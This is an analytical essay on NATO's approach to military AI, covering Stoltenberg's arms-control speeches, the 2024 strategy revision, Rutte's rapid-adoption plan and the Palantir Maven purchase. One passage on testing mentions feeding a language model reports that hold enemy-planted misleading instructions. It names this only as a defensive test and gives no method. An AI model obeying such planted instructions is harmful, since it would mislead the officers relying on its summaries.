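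Stoltenberg still supported arms control agreements despite the war. He said that they "are made between adversaries", that governments had reached some of the most successful ones when tensions were high, and that this could happen again. The INF Treaty only partly supports this. The missile deployments that led to it came at a tense time, but relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving by 1987, whereas they were getting worse in April 2023.

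A Polish official asked how NATO might react to the plan for Belarus. Stoltenberg answered that NATO had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture that required it to change its own. He said that since 2014 the alliance had put combat-ready troops and more equipment in the east, stepped up air and naval patrols, raised the readiness of its forces and increased defence spending. He did not mention AI or drones, or present new technology as a substitute for troops.

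At the Washington summit in July 2024, while Stoltenberg was still in office, NATO and Ukraine launched a plan for cooperation on innovation. NATO says Ukraine needs to adopt new technology quickly and combine it with traditional warfighting to counter Russia's advantages in armour, artillery and manpower. This makes it harder to win support for limits on autonomy. An outnumbered army has a strong reason to want drones that need fewer operators, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself is more useful when jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

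### The speech of 18 April 2023

In Washington, Stoltenberg repeated his point that governments cannot count algorithms as they count warheads. As an alternative, he wanted "confidence-building, transparency, verification and compliance for a new era", which went further than the transparency and predictability he had asked for in 2019.

Governments could start on confidence-building and transparency fairly easily, because neither requires showing anyone secret code. Verification would require access to the software or a good substitute, and enforcing compliance would require responding when a state cheated. Stoltenberg did not explain how either would work, but he said the Allies still had to develop the expertise to understand these risks.

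He gave one example from outside AI, Britain's work at the UN on norms for behaviour in space, including preventing the use of anti-satellite missiles. He said all the Allies and many other states supported it. Such norms limit conduct, so they do not depend on counting weapons. Violations are also easier to detect than they would be with AI, because other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite. They cannot tell from the wreck of a truck hit by a drone whether a person or a program chose the target.

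In April 2023, Stoltenberg also said that NATO wanted a "universal gold standard" for using new technology responsibly in defence, and that its AI strategy was the start. This was ambitious, because the strategy's principles were voluntary and the review board had begun work on its certification standard only ten weeks earlier.

### The offer to China

Stoltenberg's prepared remarks on China were mostly about nuclear weapons. He said that China might have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and would itself benefit from arms control. The offer on AI came afterwards, when Jan Gammelgaard of the Danish foreign ministry asked what the Allies could do in practice to engage Beijing.

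Stoltenberg replied that NATO did not regard China as an adversary, that he had met its foreign minister some months before, and that NATO and Chinese officials talked regularly. These contacts already covered the military use of new technologies, including AI. He said the next step would be to engage China on NATO's values and principles and "to perhaps agree on some rules of the road for responsible use". His staff were in contact with their counterparts in Beijing to follow this up.

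The Japan Times reported that NATO wanted "to strike a deal with China", which is stronger than what Stoltenberg said. He proposed no text, date or forum, and he put "perhaps" before the only part that would have been an agreement. The Allies had not adopted the offer as a common position, as they had done with the AI strategy, though a Secretary General would be unlikely to raise such an idea in front of Allied officials if he expected them to reject it.

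The setting was not ideal for persuading China. Just before Stoltenberg answered, Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, told the same Danish official that Xi Jinping intended to change the rules-based international order. She also said that any alliance able to build communication with China and increase transparency should do so. Beijing could have taken either remark as the American position.

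### How one alliance's rules could become universal

Herzog and Kunertova describe NATO's principles partly as a way to show the world that the alliance intends to shape how governments manage new technology. China did not help write them. The Allies had adopted them in a strategy meant to protect their lead over rivals, and Johnson's team at the Pentagon saw its toolkit partly as a way to contrast American values with China's. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a "universal" standard was really NATO's own.

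The principles are broad enough that China could accept most of them without changing much. Few governments would object in public to lawful, reliable and governable AI. Specific rules, such as a maximum error rate or a duty to let others examine test records, would mean more, but the Allies had not accepted those themselves. NATO could not easily have asked Beijing for more than it required of its own members.

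Stoltenberg could have started from the guiding principles of 2019, which China had endorsed as a party to the CCW and with which NATO promised to align in 2022. He would then have avoided asking China to sign up to an alliance's document. But as became obvious in Geneva, a text that every major power accepts tends to be weak.

If NATO's governments bought only certified systems, firms that also sell elsewhere might build all their products to the same standard. This could influence countries that import weapons from Allied firms, but it would have much less effect on China, which has a large arms industry. The approach also depends on a finished standard that governments agree to require.

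Narrower rules might have had a better chance with Beijing. Ships of rival navies follow common rules to avoid collisions because neither side wants an accident and each can see what the other does. NATO countries and China could, for instance, agree to keep armed drones a minimum distance from each other's warships. Radar would show a breach, and neither side would need to inspect the other's algorithms or share its values. Such a rule would reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation that Stoltenberg had been warning about since 2019, though it would not cover how a drone chooses its targets.

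## The 2024 revision and what followed his departure

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, less than three months before Stoltenberg left office. The six principles stayed the same and the four aims changed little, although the technology had changed a great deal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after the Allies adopted the first strategy.

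### What the Allies added

In the public text of the revision, NATO distinguishes "narrow AI", designed for a specific task, from frontier or foundation models, which can do many complex tasks. The revision also covers generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and audio. A program that marks vehicles in drone images is narrow, while a language model could both summarise intelligence reports and draft a supply plan.

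A general-purpose model has no single well-defined use, which makes the reliability principle harder to apply, but the Allies did not rewrite the principle. The best way around the problem is probably to approve uses instead of models, and the Allies do want more "use cases" for NATO's own headquarters and agencies, all of which must follow the principles. An officer might then have permission to summarise reports with a model but not to ask it which building to attack, a rule that would be easy to break because the forbidden question takes only a few seconds to type.

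The Allies also paid more attention to what AI depends on. They want good data without unintended bias, and they note that the supply of good public data for training models may be shrinking. They expect AI to change the work of soldiers and civilian staff, which may require retraining and closer involvement of technical experts in operations. They list accountability when people and machines work together as an issue that still needs attention, so they evidently did not think their 2021 promise of clear human responsibility had settled it.

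The revision gives NATO a larger role in shaping international norms. The Allies want it to use its "convening power" to work with partner countries, international organisations, industry and academia. The list does not mention China, although Stoltenberg had suggested fifteen months earlier that NATO might agree on rules of the road with Beijing. The Allies add that NATO's use of AI should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", presumably the one from March 2024, which applies only to non-military systems.

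### Testing as the answer to haste

In the first paragraph of the revision, the Allies say it is vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Thirteen paragraphs later, they describe the safety concerns as "significant, particularly for military use". An army can act on both statements only if it can quickly tell safe uses from unsafe ones, and the Allies rely on testing for this.

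The allies want to build an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification here means engineers checking that software meets its specification, rather than inspectors checking a rival's weapons, as in arms control. Validation means checking that the software does what its users need. The test centres in DIANA's network would do some of the work, under varied technical and operational conditions. NATO would also identify existing laboratories, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certifiers, then recommend good practice.

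Suppose Norway wants a language model to summarise patrol reports. Testers could give the model 500 reports whose contents they know and count how often it leaves out a sighting or invents one. They could repeat the test with badly typed reports, and with reports containing misleading instructions of the kind an enemy might plant. If Denmark trusts the results, it can adopt the model faster and more safely, without repeating the tests.

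The plan has gaps. NATO would only recommend good practice, and the public text does not require a system that fails a test to wait. Developers replace their models often, and a new version may fail where the old one passed, so testers would have to keep repeating their work. Progress has also been slow. A NATO test range in Latvia started its first testing campaign, for drones and other uncrewed systems, in March 2026, according to NATO's timeline. That was twenty months after the Allies called for using new AI as soon as possible.

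### Disinformation, elections and cyberattacks

The Allies warn in the revision that disinformation and "AI-enabled information operations" might affect elections, divide the alliance, demoralise societies and armed forces in wartime, and weaken trust in institutions. They also mention gender-based violence carried out with the help of technology. Fake sexual images of a politician would be an example.

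They are concerned because generative AI can produce almost unlimited material that people find increasingly hard to tell from human work. A foreign agency that wanted to influence voters in a small country once needed writers fluent in the language, but a model can now write thousands of posts, each in a slightly different voice. NATO is unusually exposed because it decides by consensus, so a hostile state would not have to change opinion across the alliance if it could help one sympathetic government into office.

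Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, told Fox News before the summit that AI-assisted influence operations in peacetime or a growing crisis worried him more than AI in combat. The Allies were more cautious, writing that such operations "might" affect elections and giving no example of one that had. They also proposed little beyond monitoring and foresight, probably because NATO has no authority over elections, broadcasters or social media.

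Disinformation, sabotage and most cyberattacks are hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, the Allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. At their Wales summit in September 2014, a month before Stoltenberg took office, they agreed that a cyberattack could trigger this commitment, with the North Atlantic Council deciding case by case. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed patients would be a plausible candidate, whether or not the attackers used AI. A flood of fake videos would be a much weaker one, since nobody could show how many votes it had changed. The revised AI strategy does not address when an attack would trigger Article 5.

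Stoltenberg's speeches on arms control in 2019, 2021 and 2023 dealt with AI mainly as a weapons problem. He discussed disinformation at length in *Democracy as a Mission* (Stoltenberg, 2026), a speech he gave in Berlin on 8 January 2026 at a symposium for the seventieth birthday of Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. He recalled the "cyberattacks, hybrid threats, and disinformation campaigns" of his decade at NATO and said that "disinformation is cheap" and lost trust is hard to rebuild, but he did not mention AI. He wanted democracies to invest in education, independent media, social cohesion and the rule of law, and to treat the defence of democracy as a core security task. Leaving out AI weakens his argument little, because those remedies don't depend on whether a person or a program wrote the lie.

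### Rutte and the 24-month plan

Mark Rutte, a former Dutch prime minister, succeeded Stoltenberg in October 2024. On 23 January 2025 he told a panel on technology that NATO was innovating too slowly. He said Ukraine could settle for equipment that scored six or seven out of ten, while NATO insisted on nine or ten. According to NATO's transcript, he concluded that "speed is of the essence, not perfection". He also said that Ukraine had to introduce new technology every two weeks and that Russia took two weeks to copy it.

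Rutte's argument is strong for cheap drones. If a $400 drone misses a tank, its operator can send another. The argument is weaker for software that helps choose targets, because a program that scores six out of ten may send those drones after the wrong vehicles. Rutte was talking about military equipment in general and did not propose dropping any safety test, but he did not say which kinds of equipment need a score of nine.

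At The Hague in June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to get new technological products into Allied forces within 24 months. NATO says the plan helps governments improve their procedures, commit money and "accept risk". It also includes NATO standards of approval, to give buyers some reason to trust unfamiliar products.

Davies reported in *NATO summit* that Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, told a briefing that the alliance was in a "tech race" and that Russia had cut its product development cycle to as little as two to twelve weeks. By that measure, even 24 months is slow. NATO planned to increase testing to lower the risks of new technology, and to give a badge of approval to companies that had shown their products to the military. The badge would help a start-up find customers, but as Davies describes it, it would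 be a form of recognition, which is much less than a certificate that a product complies with the six principles.

Davies also reported that AI had cut NATO's decision time by 90%, but did not say for which task or how it was measured. A figure for total time doesn't show whether officers have less time to think. Cutting the time an officer has to check a target from ten minutes to one creates a risk as well as saving time, but if the software has only removed nine minutes of searching through files, the officer may have as much time to think as before.

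NATO's annual report on new technologies set the plan's direction in July 2024, while Stoltenberg was still Secretary General, so the plan was not purely Rutte's idea.

### The Palantir system

The clearest test of the principles under Rutte is probably Maven Smart System NATO, software that NATO bought for its own use. NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed the purchase from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). It bought the software for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations. Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training centre in Norway, called the software the alliance's first AI-enabled system for command and control in war.

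The system brings together data that commanders would otherwise have to collect from separate sources. According to DefenseScoop, NATO told reporters that it uses large language models and other kinds of AI to combine intelligence, help with targeting and planning, and speed up decisions.

The Allies agreed to buy Palantir's Maven without a competition because nine member countries were already using it, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The purchase took six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history. If that figure is exact, the process began in the last days of Stoltenberg's term. Noah Sylvia, quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), called the pace "insane by defence standards". But a slow purchase is not automatically safer, because, according to Sylvia, defence software usually takes years to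 buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then.

The principles should apply to this system more firmly than to almost any other, because a NATO agency was buying it for a NATO command and the revised strategy requires AI use cases in NATO's own bodies to follow them. Officials spoke about responsibility in more general terms. Ellermann-Kingombe wanted data sharing "governed by common standards" that respected national sovereignty and strengthened trust, as quoted in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, quoted Vice Admiral Morley saying that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what the system could do. Morley wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints and urged care over the data going in and out. These remarks are sensible, but in them neither official mentioned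 the six principles or testing the system against them.

The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system had met all of the command's requirements and received security accreditation for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said NATO could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

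Security accreditation matters because an intruder in such a system could learn NATO's plans or corrupt its data, but accreditation does not show whether the system helps officers pick the right targets. NATO could give better evidence of that without revealing much to an enemy, for example by publishing how often officers reject the system's suggestions in exercises. A rate close to zero would suggest either that the suggestions were excellent or that officers had stopped checking them.

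### The Ankara summit and Rutte's message on arms control

Allied leaders met in Ankara in July 2026 and, by NATO's account, agreed on measures to produce and buy more technology. The Innovation Scale-Up Package includes a public statement to industry of what the Allies need, an appeal for private capital, and help for companies to use existing factories, including civilian ones. Another initiative, Drone Edge, is to put more than 40 billion dollars into defences against drones over five years. It includes a marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO has tested.

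The leaders also want five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, a modest sign that they do not expect autonomy to replace pilots soon. NATO's summary of the summit's technology decisions mentions no new rules for AI.

Four months earlier, Rutte had addressed NATO's annual arms control conference in Berlin, part of the series where Stoltenberg had made his remark about algorithms. According to NATO's text, Rutte said that AI and other new technologies could improve transparency and "strengthen arms control verification and compliance". He acknowledged that new technologies "can bring risks", but said they could also make the Allies much better at deterrence and defence. Stoltenberg had also made the point about verification in 2019, but he had paired it with a call for norms on the new technologies themselves, which Rutte did not repeat.

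Rutte's message was short and mostly about nuclear weapons, so the omission does not prove that he opposes norms. The expiry of New START the month before may also partly explain it. Still, this was the obvious occasion for a Secretary General to ask for rules on military AI, and Stoltenberg had used it to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

### Whether speed has displaced norms

NATO's emphasis has shifted since Stoltenberg left, and its main decisions on technology have been about adopting, financing and manufacturing it. The Allies put responsible use first among their aims in both AI strategies, but NATO's web page of November 2026 lists faster adoption first and responsible use second. The order of a list is weak evidence of a shift, but it is consistent with those decisions.

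The change from Stoltenberg to Rutte is smaller than their speeches suggest. Fast adoption was already one of the four aims in 2021. Under Stoltenberg, the Allies also wrote "as soon as possible" and started work on the plan that became the 24-month limit. Norms were prominent in Stoltenberg's speeches, but they never had a budget like DIANA's or a deadline like Rutte's. NATO has not withdrawn the principles and still presents them on its website as part of its policy. The Data and AI Review Board also still exists.

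NATO argues that speed and responsibility support each other. In the revised strategy, the Allies write that NATO should "accelerate the responsible adoption" of AI. Commanders will hesitate to use untested software, and governments will hesitate to buy it, so trusted tests can remove a cause of delay. And if better software would tell a bus from a troop carrier more reliably, an army that waits three years for it may kill more civilians in the meantime.

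This argument works well when a system passes its tests. If a system fails a test in its 23rd month, however, the public texts do not settle which commitment comes first. The deadline has an advantage because anyone can see that a project is late, while the principles set no error rate above which a system counts as unsafe. An official under pressure will probably find it easier to narrow the test than to explain the delay. NATO could correct this by stating that the 24-month deadline never overrides a failed safety test, which would require little change if its officials already work that way.

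### Stoltenberg on AI since leaving NATO

As Norway's finance minister, Stoltenberg has dealt with AI as an investment. In June 2026, *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026) reported that he was not worried about a possible bubble in AI shares. He thought Norway's oil fund, which invests the state's petroleum income abroad, had to take part in both market rises and falls.

He had been more guarded about relying on the stock market when he presented his budget to parliament on 15 October 2025. He said that a quarter of the state's budget came from the fund's returns and that responsible policy could not depend on future luck (Stoltenberg, 2025, *Et budsjett for å trygge økonomien, fellesskapet og landet*). The two positions are compatible because the government planned to spend 2.8% of the fund's value in 2026, and an investor who withdraws so little can wait out a crash. He also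 mentioned hybrid threats and digital resilience in the speech, but not AI.

His own government took up the control of AI on 21 September 2026, when Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an international appeal. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by then, according to Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The full list in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026) does not include Stoltenberg. The signatories are heads of state or government, foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission, so the absence of a finance minister is not evidence of his opinion.

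The appeal has three main demands:

- AI companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore an international AI institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when someone crosses an agreed limit.

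The third demand resembles the verification and compliance that Stoltenberg asked for in 2023, although he was speaking about weapons and the appeal covers the most advanced AI models. The first demand is stricter than anything in NATO's public strategy, which recommends good testing practice to governments but does not oblige them to let outsiders evaluate their systems. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, but the 20 do not include the United States, Britain or France. When an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he conceded that it was a fair question. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research.
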